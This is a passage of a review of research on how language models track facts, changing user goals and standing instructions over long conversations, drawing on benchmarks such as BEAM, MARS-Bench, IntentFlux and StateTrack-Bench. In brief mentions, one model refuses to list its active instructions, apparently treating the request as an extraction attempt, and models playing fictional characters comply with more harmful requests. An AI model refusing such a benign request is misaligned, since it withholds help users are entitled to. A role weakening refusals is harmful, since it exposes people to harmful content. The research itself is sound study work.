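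When a user's situation changes, as when Maya gives up the cabin for a flat, the model should go by the latest message. But if a user says they have never been to a webinar and elsewhere describes attending one, at least one statement is false, and the model should ask the user to clarify. Models almost never asked. The grading scheme gives credit for mentioning either claim, so a model that only repeated one of them should have earned about a quarter of the marks. The scores were close to zero, which suggests that strict grading by the judge model also lowered them.

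For the order of events, Tavakoli and colleagues used Kendall's tau-b, which compares events in pairs. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

If the true order is A, B, C and the model lists A, C, B, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Random orders would average zero. The models scored about 0.2 at every length and with every method, so better access to the messages did not help them put events in order. A model needs to be able to do this to notice that Ruth's jokes came before her insults.

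### What a combined memory adds

LIGHT gives the model three things to read before it answers:

- *Search results.* After every exchange, a model extracts names, attributes and a short summary, which serve as an index. A search of the index then returns the original messages, so the answering model reads the user's own words and not a paraphrase.
- *Recent messages.* The latest exchanges always go in, whatever the question is.
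- *A scratchpad.* A model adds notes after each exchange. When the notes pass 30,000 tokens, another model compresses them to 15,000. At question time, a filter removes the parts that have nothing to do with the question.

According to Tavakoli and colleagues, LIGHT beat the stronger of the two alternatives by 3.5 to 12.69 per cent, depending on the model. These are relative gains, so the average score at a million tokens rose only from 0.29 with search to 0.32 with LIGHT. They also report a gain of 155.7 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick at 10 million tokens, but that compares LIGHT with a model given only the end of the conversation. For Gemini 2.0 Flash at that length, plain search did slightly better than LIGHT.

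The researchers then removed one part at a time. At a million tokens, leaving out the scratchpad lowered the score on summaries from 0.32 to 0.17, and leaving out search lowered the score on changed facts from 0.36 to 0.19. So notes help with the overall course of a conversation, and search helps with particular facts. Leaving out the recent messages raised the average slightly, from 0.31 to 0.33, although at 10 million tokens every part helped. The effect of recent messages depends on where the evidence for the questions is, and at a million tokens only 9 per cent of it was in the last tenth of the conversation. In the friends' chat, Tomas asks about the deposit minutes after Ruth's threat, and a memory system without recent messages could miss the threat.

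More memory also made models less likely to decline questions whose answer the user had never given. Models that saw only five exchanges correctly declined about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for LIGHT and 42 per cent for models that saw the whole transcript. With more text to draw on, a model more often finds something that looks like an answer. A model can also score well on declining because its search finds nothing useful, so this score means little without the score for finding facts.

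### A conversation about a basketball game

BEAM asks its questions after the conversation has ended, and the tested model wrote none of the assistant's replies. In *MARS-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the model replies throughout a conversation based on records of one of 120 real basketball and ice hockey games. The model plays a fan whose television has broken and who follows the game by text on a phone. Each user message describes a few minutes of play and includes questions from a friend. A game takes about 33 exchanges, each consisting of a message and a reply.

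One item closely resembles Tomas's absence from the group chat. A friend leaves to take a phone call with 4:29 left on the clock and comes back at 2:45, and the model has to list every basket he missed. Other questions ask who would be leading if the top scorer had missed all his shots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 87 out of 100 on retrieving events and 71 on reasoning about them. Most of the others scored much lower, including GPT-4o, which got 31 and 37.

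In a quarter of the games, the friend keeps interrupting with unrelated multiple-choice maths problems. Yang and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that such shifts of purpose are a serious challenge for models. The sports questions in these games are the same kind as the reasoning questions in the uninterrupted ones. GPT-4.5 scored 41 on them with interruptions and 50 without. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67 and 71, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 67 either way and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better with interruptions. The two sets also use different games, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence that interruptions affect scores.

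Dividing a text into turns seems to hurt models' performance more than changing the subject does. In a separate experiment, models received the same game records either as one continuous text or as 20 exchanges.

| Model | One text | 20 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| o1 | 81.4 | 63.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 79.8 | 81.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 52.8 | 45.1 |
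| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.6 | 37.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to the special tokens that chat software inserts to mark where each message begins and ends. Splitting the text raised the number of these tokens from 4 to 85. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the tokens received a large share of attention. The answer depended on a line about a missed shot by Kevin Durant. Attention to that line fell from 0.000714 with one turn to 0.000274 with 20, and the model's count of Durant's shots also changed.

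This explanation doesn't fit the results in the table well. All chat models need some way of marking messages, yet o1 lost 18 points and Claude gained two. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger version of the model whose attention the researchers mapped, improved slightly. The maps also show only that attention and accuracy fell together in one small model. The study didn't test the explanation directly, either by removing the markers while keeping the text divided or by adding markers to the continuous text.

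The models' own mistakes are another possible cause. In one game, o3-mini gave the first score correctly as 4–0, but its scores were wrong by the third reply and stayed wrong to the end, when it gave 33–30 instead of 50–49. Yang and colleagues observe that the model tended to build on its previous answers instead of going back to the game record. A wrong reply then works like the wrong entry in a running record, even though the correct data are still in the transcript. In the group chat, if the assistant once calls Ruth's remarks banter, it will read that description again at every later turn.

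### Does it matter where a message stands?

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), the best-known study of how the position of information affects models' answers, Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a series of passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models did best when that passage came first or last and worse when it was in between. With long series, GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes did worse with the answer in the middle than with no passages at all.

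By 2025 the pattern had changed, at least in conversations about sport. Yang and colleagues asked models about the first quarter of a game after each of its four quarters. Most models did worst after the last quarter, even though the first quarter was then at the start of the transcript, where the 2023 pattern would predict fairly good accuracy. Between the first quarter and the last, accuracy fell from 82 to 62 per cent for o1 and from 62 to 33 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, so distance from the question seems to have mattered more than being in the middle. Even distance hardly mattered for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 91 per cent after the first quarter and 88 per cent after the last.

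Current models can take in far more text than a description of a basketball game. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a context window of a million tokens, and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives 1.05 million for OpenAI's model. How well models use such a window depends on the task, as the GraphWalks test illustrates. Its prompt is a very long list of connections between the points of a network. In one version, Parents, the model has to find the points that lead directly to a given one. In another, breadth-first search, it has to find all the points a certain number of steps away. If the connections recorded who told whom a piece of news, Parents would involve finding who told Ruth, and the search would involve finding who heard it at third hand.

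The score, F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are right (P) with the share of right answers that it found (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

According to Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on Parents with a million tokens. On the breadth-first search, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1 at the same lengths. The Mythos 5 scores are averages of five trials at maximum effort, according to jc-aiwiki. Other models score much lower, with an average of 0.35 out of 1 across the seven models in LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, which covers searches through more than 128,000 tokens.

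At a million tokens, a model that finds nearly every direct connection still makes many mistakes when it has to follow several in a row. These figures are for Mythos 5, which is two versions older than Fable 5.2, and they don't cover Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the gap may have narrowed since. Current models can follow long chains. In Lee's experiment, three of them followed 1,000 room swaps without a mistake, but those swaps came in order, whereas searching through a network requires jumping around the text. On BEAM, scores were lowest for contradictions and for working out times, and no method helped much with the order of events, but the models tested were older and weaker, so little can be inferred about current ones.

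### When no message contains the answer

Even the hardest GraphWalks question contains all the information needed to answer it, and a program could compute the answer. Goals are often less explicit. Suppose Maya had never asked for a ground-floor flat. After breaking her ankle, she asks only how many steps lead up to the cabin and whether taxis drive out to the lake. She never says that the cabin no longer suits her. A search for what Maya wants would return message 12, where she asks for the cheapest cabin by the lake, although her needs have changed since then.

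With moods, each message may also be weak evidence by itself. Imagine that by message 150 Ruth has sent Ilya six curt replies, and that each is 1.5 times as likely if she is angry with him as if she is merely having a bad week. Suppose the odds of anger were 1 to 4 beforehand. If the replies count as independent evidence, the odds after *n* of them are

(1/4) × 1.5ⁿ.

One curt reply gives odds of 0.375 to 1 that Ruth is angry, or a probability of 27 per cent. Six give odds of 2.85 to 1, or 74 per cent. A model that retrieved only one of the six would have good reason to think that Ruth is probably not angry. To conclude that she probably is, it has to weigh the replies together, and few memory tests require anything like this.

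Searching can also distort the evidence. If a memory system looks for messages that resemble "Ruth is angry with Ilya", it tends to return her sharpest remarks and leave out the friendly ones, which count against the idea. It may also leave out her messages to Maya and Tomas. If she has been just as short with them, a bad week is a better explanation than anger at Ilya. To judge her mood, a model needs a fair sample of what she wrote, in order, including messages that look irrelevant.

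BEAM includes conversations about burnout, bereavement, childhood trauma and a break-up, but recognising how the user feels is not one of the ten abilities it tests. Separate tests of emotional memory cover that. In retrieval tests, the model can also learn from the question what to look for. For example, the basketball question includes when the friend left and when he returned. But in the group chat, Tomas does not mention that he was away, and nobody asks whether Ruth is getting angrier.

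## Following a user whose goal changes

Users rarely state everything they want in their first message. They add details, correct themselves and sometimes end up asking for something else, as Maya does when she gives up the cabin for a flat. Some researchers have tested models with users who reveal a fixed goal bit by bit, and others with users whose goal changes. In both cases, models usually do worse than when they receive the final request in a single message.

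### A fixed goal, revealed in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split the requests for 600 tasks into short pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and chooses the piece that fits best next. The conversation ends when the model being tested answers correctly or the pieces run out, so a model often gets several attempts.

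The study covered 15 models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Splitting the request lowered scores by an average of 39 per cent. When the researchers sent the same pieces together as a list, models kept 95.1 per cent of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Splitting the request into two pieces was enough to lower the scores of the two models they tested for this. Translation was an exception, as the same two models translated a document about as well when the user sent it two sentences at a time as when they got it whole, probably because a new sentence hardly changes the translation of the earlier ones.

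Laban and colleagues also ran every conversation ten times to separate lost ability from lost reliability. For each task they calculated

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. Four of the six kinds of task score either 0 or 100, and on these, two models can have the same average score of 60 but very different reliability. A model that solves each task in six runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model that always solves six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four has an average aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of zero. So splitting a request mostly made models solve a task in some runs and fail it in others, and made relatively few tasks impossible.

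### Unreliable models or misread users?

Laban and colleagues think that models answer too early, guess at missing details and then build on their guesses. In maths and programming, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first gave a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The researchers didn't control when models answered, so other differences between the conversations may explain part of the gap. Correct programs were also 27 per cent longer when the request was split across messages, which suggests that they contained leftovers from earlier attempts. If the researchers are right, training models to wait or ask questions should reduce the drop in scores.

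Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between what users mean and what models assume. A model trained to be helpful guesses what a typical user would want. If the user then adds a detail without objecting, the model takes the guess as accepted. They write the chance of a reply as a sum over everything the user might want:

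P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation).

The factor P(intent | conversation) corresponds to state estimation, and P(reply | intent) to state use. Liu and colleagues argue that the failure is in estimation. They predict that larger models won't fix this, because larger models only get better at guessing what the average user wants. They argue that a separate model should help by rewriting the conversation as one complete request, following rules drawn from the user's past conversations. They tested this approach on four of Laban's six kinds of task.

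| Model | Complete request | Split request | Split request, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

GPT-4o-mini's score rose only to 56.5 with a memory system and to 54.7 with a summary. This suggests that its errors were not simply due to losing track of what the user said.

However, the gain from rewriting fits both accounts. Liu and colleagues' theory assumes that the conversation lacks information the model needs. That is true at the start, but by the end the user has supplied every piece. One of their rules for the rewriting model is to use only what the user said and ignore the AI's replies. Rewriting may therefore work because it removes the model's early guesses. Another of Laban's experiments also suggests that the earlier conversation hurts performance. When the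 user restated every piece in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored on the complete request.

Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) spread the answer options of medical questions over several turns. Accuracy fell by 29.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B, 16.8 for GPT-4o and 2.3 for GPT-5.2. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 lost 16.2 points between the first question and the second, twice as much as GPT-4o, though it still scored higher. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, reran all six of Laban's task types and found a loss of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 19.3 for GPT-4o. Newer models still lose points, but often fewer than older ones, which counts against the prediction that scale cannot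 help.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found the drop in performance on questions that require combining several facts, with and without a search tool. Splitting a question changes what the search finds, even if the pieces preserve its meaning.

### Reveal, revise, switch

Jay's target is 60 snowballs throughout, whether or not the model knows it yet. To study goals that really change, Tack and colleagues describe the user's intent at message *t* as

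I_t = (f_t, C_t, C_t^rev, y_t).

Here f is the task, C its details, C^rev the details the user has revealed so far, and y the right answer. This resembles the older slot-based tracking, except that the task can change too. A user can change the situation in three ways:

- *Reveal*: the user mentions a new detail. The intent stays the same, but the model knows more about it.
- *Revision*: the user changes the value of a detail already mentioned.
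- *Switch*: the user moves to a different task that shares some details with the old one.

The following invented example uses each kind of change twice.

| User message | What the user does | Change | Details revealed so far | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the total cost of a flat at 100 euros a night | Start | 100 a night | Not yet known |
| 2 | Says the stay is two nights | Reveal | 100 a night, 2 nights | 200 |
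| 3 | Corrects the price to 120 | Revision | 120 a night, 2 nights | 240 |
| 4 | Asks how much is left to pay on arrival | Switch | 120 a night, 2 nights | Not yet known |
| 5 | Mentions a deposit of 40, already paid | Reveal | 120 a night, 2 nights, 40 paid | 200 |
| 6 | Corrects the stay to three nights | Revision | 120 a night, 3 nights, 40 paid | 320 |
| 7 | Asks what the whole stay costs each of four people | Switch | 120 a night, 3 nights | 90 |

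The deposit reduced the amount due on arrival, but it is part of the total cost, so the final calculation is 120 × 3 / 4 = 90. A model that still subtracts the deposit would answer 80, one that uses the old price would answer 75, and one that uses the old number of nights would answer 60.

Tack and colleagues' conversations have the same structure, with up to seven user messages and six changes. A script generates most of the user's messages. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved from a single complete request and the percentage solved after the changes.

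| Model | Grade-school maths | Database queries | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
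| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

In maths, every model lost between 16 and 22 points on problems it could otherwise solve almost perfectly. The losses in the other columns vary much more. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 2 points on software, which is one task out of 50, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost none.

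The three zeros are not good evidence of how well models track goals. Tack and colleagues link them to the limit of 100 tool calls per user message, which some models used up. In the software tasks, fewer than 4% of calls ran or edited any code, while the rest explored files. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 had a limit of 200, so their software scores are not directly comparable with the others.

Switches generally lowered scores the most. GPT 5.5 solved 96 per cent of the maths problems after two reveals, 97 per cent after two revisions and 87.5 per cent after two switches. In search, however, two reveals cut its score from 65 to 46, while two switches cut it only to 62. In maths, models also did worse when a reveal or revision followed the last switch than when the conversation ended right after it. With a later reveal or revision, they had to combine details from before the switch with newer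 ones.

### Knowing the goal and acting on it

A model can give a wrong final answer because it misjudged the goal or because it judged the goal correctly but failed to act on it. To test the model's judgement of the goal separately, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each message in the maths conversations to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 96 per cent of the time with two revisions, but only 82 per cent with two switches. In a separate test on database queries, they gave GPT 5.5 the correct current request with every later message. This raised its score after two switches from 65 to 75 per cent, while it scored 80 per cent when given the single complete request.

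Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the same distinction in *When Users Change Their Minds*, using a benchmark called IntentFlux. Its simulated user replaces some requirements and withdraws others. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the grade.

Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the number of items the user replaced or withdrew rose from about 1.6 to 4.7 per conversation. The conversations also grew from 13.2 to 37.1 turns on average, so Zhang and colleagues ran a control with another model, Qwen3.5-122B. In the control, the user stated the full final request at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed, with the same number of turns as the changing version. The model scored 0.734, close to the 0.778 it scored when the whole request came in a single message and far above its 0.469 when the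 requirements changed, so length alone explains little of the loss. On maths problems, however, it scored 0.667 in both the control and the changing version, compared with 0.952 for a single message. The researchers attribute this to the model committing to an answer too early, though the control included only 21 maths problems.

Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, produced fully correct solutions 58 to 64 per cent of the time when given a single message, but only 18 to 26 per cent of the time in the hardest conversations.

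To find out how much of the loss comes from misjudging the goal, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B different kinds of help at medium difficulty.

| What the model receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| The final request alone | 0.778 |
| The conversation plus the true final state | 0.549 |
| The conversation plus another model's estimate of the state | 0.467 |
| The conversation alone | 0.367 |

The total loss is 0.778 − 0.367 = 0.411. Supplying the true state recovers 0.182 of it, or 44 per cent, so this part comes from errors in estimating the state. The other 56 per cent remains even when the model is given the correct requirements, so it comes from a failure to use the state. The model does the tasks much better without the conversation, so this failure doesn't show that it can't do them. The old requirements and the model's earlier work are still in the context and may interfere.

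The estimate in the third row comes from a separate model that updates a list of active requirements after every message. The list may not explain the improvement. In a rerun with equal computing effort, the full system scored 0.428 and a plain recap of the conversation scored 0.441, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Compressing the history helped little or not at all. A rolling summary scored 0.354, perhaps because it can keep both an old value and its replacement without marking which one applies.

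Users can help a model follow a changed goal by repeating their final request. In a test with live tools, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.697 when the goal never changed and 0.594 when it did. When the simulated user repeated the final request at the end, the score was 0.720. A test in which the simulated user repeats the request by default would therefore miss the problem.

### When the right reply is to object

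Sometimes a model has to use what it knows about the user's situation to question the latest request. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 490 scenarios about everyday matters such as money, travel and work. Conversations last about nine exchanges, and the simulated user reacts to what the model writes. Of the nine models tested, Kimi-K3 passed the most scenarios (59.59 per cent) and Qwen3.6-27B the fewest (42.86 per cent).

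| Type of scenario | What the last reply has to do | Average pass rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful constraints | Apply the latest facts to the right people or things | 92% | 87–96% |
| Constraint collision | Satisfy requirements from different turns together | 57% | 49–79% |
| Preference override | Put a firm rule above a preference | 57% | 48–73% |
| Goal shift | Return to an unsettled decision before helping with details | 25% | 11–54% |
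| Scope creep | Recognise that a plan has outgrown the user's means | 25% | 10–44% |

In one scope-creep scenario, the owner of a small bakery has two part-time employees and about $8,000 in monthly revenue. The conversation starts with a modest partnership with a coffee shop. The owner then adds daily deliveries at 6 a.m., a staffed counter, catering, an online shop and subscription boxes, and finally asks for a rollout plan. Each addition looks reasonable by itself, but to pass, the model has to point out that the business cannot support all of them together.

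Losing track of information across turns explains only part of these failures. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Chen and colleagues took cases that models consistently failed and put all the user's information into one prompt. The models then passed 81 per cent of the stateful cases and 34 per cent of the scope-creep cases, but only 1 of 64 goal-shift cases. Spreading the information over several turns therefore cannot be the main reason for the goal-shift failures. The models seem to go along with the latest request even when the same message contains all the information that counts against it.

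The benchmark's designers decided whether a model should object, which is also a matter of judgement. Human reviewers checked 100 scenarios and found 87 acceptable on all three criteria, including whether the pass rules allowed reasonable alternatives.

### Do a model's own earlier replies mislead it?

By the time Maya asks for a flat, the transcript may contain several messages from the assistant recommending cabins. To test how much such replies matter, Li and colleagues took completed conversations built from Laban's split tasks and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write the last reply again.

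Across 2,973 conversations and five models, the average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, when the models worked without their earlier replies. Scores for calls to other software rose by 0.223, while scores for programming fell by 0.133, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful to build on. DeepSeek V3.2's average score fell by 0.149.

On tasks that are either right or wrong, the change turned 303 of 595 failures (51 per cent) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, a net gain of 108 successes across 1,924 conversations. The 51 per cent figure probably exaggerates the harm from earlier replies, since some failed conversations would also succeed if rerun unchanged. The shorter transcript does not explain the improvement. In a subset of 264 conversations, the average gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 when the researchers repeated the word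 to match the length of the original reply.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the request had clearly lowered the score. At least one replacement helped in 63.7 per cent of these conversations, although some of the improvements may have been due to chance, since they tested about six replies per conversation. Most individual replacements changed nothing, and about a tenth made the result worse. A reply's effect was almost unrelated to how close it was to the end, so a rule such as deleting the oldest replies would not reliably remove the harmful ones.

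*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found that models often answer just as well without their past replies. It uses the term *context pollution* for errors, made-up details and stylistic habits that spread from one reply to the next. Earlier replies therefore explain part of the loss in long conversations, but deleting them all would also remove useful work. If Maya asks which of the cabins had a ground-floor bedroom, the assistant needs its earlier recommendations to answer.

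### From dozens of turns to hundreds

All of these conversations are short. The longest, in the hardest version of IntentFlux, average 37 turns, compared with 300 in the friends' chat. Tack and colleagues' conversations have 14 turns, and TurnFlow's have about 18. Most of the studies use simulated or scripted users, and none of the results above cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

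The control in IntentFlux suggests that the number of changes matters more than the number of turns. Maya changes her goal only once in 300 messages, which may be easier for a model to follow than six changes in 14. But the extra turns in that control contained only confirmations, whereas the friends' messages are full of competing wishes that might interfere with hers.

It is also unclear how losses add up. GPT 5.1 stated the user's goal correctly 89 per cent of the time with one switch and 82 per cent with two. If every further switch lowered the rate by the same proportion, it would be about 43 per cent after ten:

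0.89 × (0.82 / 0.89)⁹ ≈ 0.43.

If the loss stopped after the second switch, the rate would stay at 82 per cent. In *ThReadMed-QA*, GPT-4o and Gemini did level off after the patient's second question, but Llama kept getting worse through the sixth. Only 40 of the 238 conversations reached a sixth question.

Most of the changes in these tests are also explicit. For example, Tack and colleagues' script introduces corrections with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that". Scores on explicit changes are a poor guide to how often a model would notice an implicit one, such as the change implied by Maya's questions about steps and taxis.

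## Keeping standing instructions, goals and role over many turns

At message 6 of the friends' chat, Ilya tells the assistant to quote all prices per person, and he doesn't bring the rule up again until message 210. For the roughly 200 messages in between, the assistant has to keep applying the rule while the conversation moves on to other things, but it doesn't have to work out any new wish. It also has to keep to its role, which nobody in the chat mentions, just as an agent has to keep to the task it receives at the start of a long run.

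### Restating a rule and obeying it

A model that breaks a rule may have lost track of the rule, or it may still be able to state it. Zhu and Yuan built StateTrack-Bench to tell these cases apart. Each conversation begins with one standing instruction, such as never recommending a product above $50. The user then asks related questions that don't repeat the rule. After 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12 turns (a turn is a user message and its reply), the researchers copy the conversation. In one copy, they ask the next ordinary question and check whether the reply obeys the rule. In the other, they ask the model to list its active instructions. Because the copies are separate, asking about the rule cannot remind the model to follow it.

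For each conversation, let r = 1 if the model restates the rule and b = 1 if it obeys. Over N conversations,

gap = (number of conversations with r = 1 and b = 0) / N.

Suppose a model is given a rule in each of ten conversations. In six it can restate the rule and obeys it, in two it can restate the rule but breaks it, and in two it obeys the rule but cannot restate it. The model restates the rule in eight conversations and obeys it in eight, so the two averages are equal. But the gap, meaning the share of conversations in which it breaks a rule it can restate, is 2/10 = 0.2.

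In one case, every reply had to end with its exact word count in brackets. GPT-5.4-mini answered a question about the weather sensibly but left out the count, although it restated the rule correctly in the other copy of the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a count but refused to say which instructions were active.

Seven models wrote 875 replies in the main test, and 79 of the replies failed. In 70 of those failures (88.6 per cent), the model could restate the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures, but the share is still 84.4 per cent without it. On these figures, a memory system that only retrieves the text of a rule would prevent few failures.

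The 88.6 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks, because a reply passes only if it both obeys the rule and answers the user's question properly, so a failure need not be a broken rule. When Zhu and Yuan scored the two separately on 70 further replies, 30 failed the combined standard, but 17 of those 30 had obeyed the rule. Only 3 of the 70 replies broke a rule that the model could restate, while 10 obeyed one that it did not restate. Gemini restated the rule in none of its ten conversations in this smaller test, although it had done so in 43 of its 47 failures in the main test. Some models may mistake a request to list all their instructions for an attempt to extract confidential ones, and a refusal counts as failing to recall. Models clearly do break rules they can recall, but the measured rate depends heavily on how the researchers ask and what they count.

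### Does adherence collapse?

Zhu and Yuan call the failure *State Integrity Collapse*. These are the percentages of replies that passed:

| Model | Turn 3 | Turn 12 | All five depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 88 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92 | 96 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64 | 54 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 96 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96 | 100 | 98.4 |
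| Qwen3.6-Plus | 92 | 96 | 95.2 |
| Average | 90.9 | 90.0 | 91.0 |

The average barely changes with depth. Three models improved by 4 points, which is one conversation out of the 25 each model had at each depth. Only Gemini fell by more than 4 points, and it was already failing more than a third of the time at turn 3. "Collapse" describes six of the seven models poorly and Gemini only partly, because it implies that a model follows a rule at first and then stops.

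Models decline more in the longer tests. Across 40 conversations, DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 100 per cent at turn 20 to 95 at turn 50, GPT-5.4 from 92.5 to 82.5 and Gemini from 47.5 to 32.5. A second test left out Gemini and gave the other six models exact rules about numbers, format and conditions. They obeyed 94.4 per cent of the time at turn 12, 95.8 at turn 30 and 90.3 at turn 50. Each figure is based on 72 replies, so the difference between turns 12 and 50 is three replies. In all seven failures at turn 50, the model could restate the rule. Five involved counting something within its own reply, which a model can also get wrong in its first reply, so these may have little to do with the length of the conversation.

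A much smaller model declined faster. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in 240 scripted conversations of four to eight turns, where a turn is again a message and its reply. The user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, and a program checks every reply. The share of active rules the model obeyed fell from 88.7% at the first turn to 65.3% at the eighth. But the first message sets only one or two rules, and up to three can be active later, so some of the fall may come from having more rules to follow.

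### Reminders, right and wrong

Having Llama write out its rules before each reply made everything worse, even though writing out the steps had helped models follow room swaps.

| | Plain chat | Model lists its rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active rules obeyed | 0.793 | 0.587 |
| Share of withdrawn rules still followed | 0.109 | 0.162 |
| Share of conversations without a mistake | 0.275 | 0.088 |

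The list of instructions that served as the model's reminder was exactly right only 0.3 per cent of the time. The model omitted rules, mixed them up, invented new ones from the content of the task, and never recorded that the user had withdrawn anything.

A correct list does help. When Varshney and Yadav supplied a list compiled by a program, the share of rules obeyed rose from 0.799 to 0.877 in another set of 300 conversations. Zhu and Yuan put the active rule in front of the model at every turn, rewrote it as a condition that software could check, and allowed up to two retries. Together, these steps raised Gemini's score at turn 12 from 54.0 to 78.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 88.0 to 96.0. The reminder alone recovered about 62 per cent of the lost compliance and used about 13 per cent more tokens.

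These gains depend on the rule still being in force. If the assistant in the group chat kept the note "prices per person" after message 210, the note would work against Ilya's new instruction. Zhu and Yuan tested this by having the user change or withdraw a rule while the reminder kept the old version. The models then followed the old rule in 26 of 35 replies (74.3 per cent). They did so once with no reminder and never with an updated one. In one conversation, the user had changed the required last word from END to DONE, but the reply still ended in END.

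Naming a withdrawn rule can make a model more likely to follow it, at least if the model is small. Varshney and Yadav gave Llama a list that included withdrawn rules under a heading telling it to ignore them. Llama followed the withdrawn rules at a rate of 0.380, compared with 0.130 when it had no list.

They also trained the model to keep its own list. It then wrote the exact list for 92 per cent of turns in conversations like those it had trained on, and for about half of turns in conversations where some of the rules were unfamiliar. But in the conversations with unfamiliar rules, it followed withdrawn rules almost twice as often as before training (0.246 against 0.130). A further round of training used pairs of replies, most of which contrasted a reply that followed a withdrawn rule with one that did not. This lowered the rate to 0.094 but did not make the lists more accurate. Programs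 did all the checking, so this is better evidence than StateTrack-Bench that a model can track a rule without obeying it, though it covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training also lowered the score on IFEval, a standard test of following instructions within a single request, from 72.5 to 66.0 per cent.

### When an assigned role fades

An operator can also tell a model to play a part, such as a tutor who asks questions and never gives the answer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and a vampire. Each conversation ran for over 100 rounds, with a message and a reply in each round. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten different points and asked test questions from there.

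As the conversations grew, the models sounded less like their characters and showed less knowledge of them. Their answers to a personality questionnaire became more like those the same models gave with no role. They drifted from the role faster when users brought ordinary tasks than when users interviewed the character. The models could still read the opening instruction, because the whole conversation always fitted in the context window. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it filled less than a tenth of the window. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews one proposed cause, which is that the opening instruction receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the text grows.

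At first, models playing a character complied with more harmful requests than models with no role did. They refused more of these requests as the character faded, which was the one benefit of fading.

### The Assistant Axis

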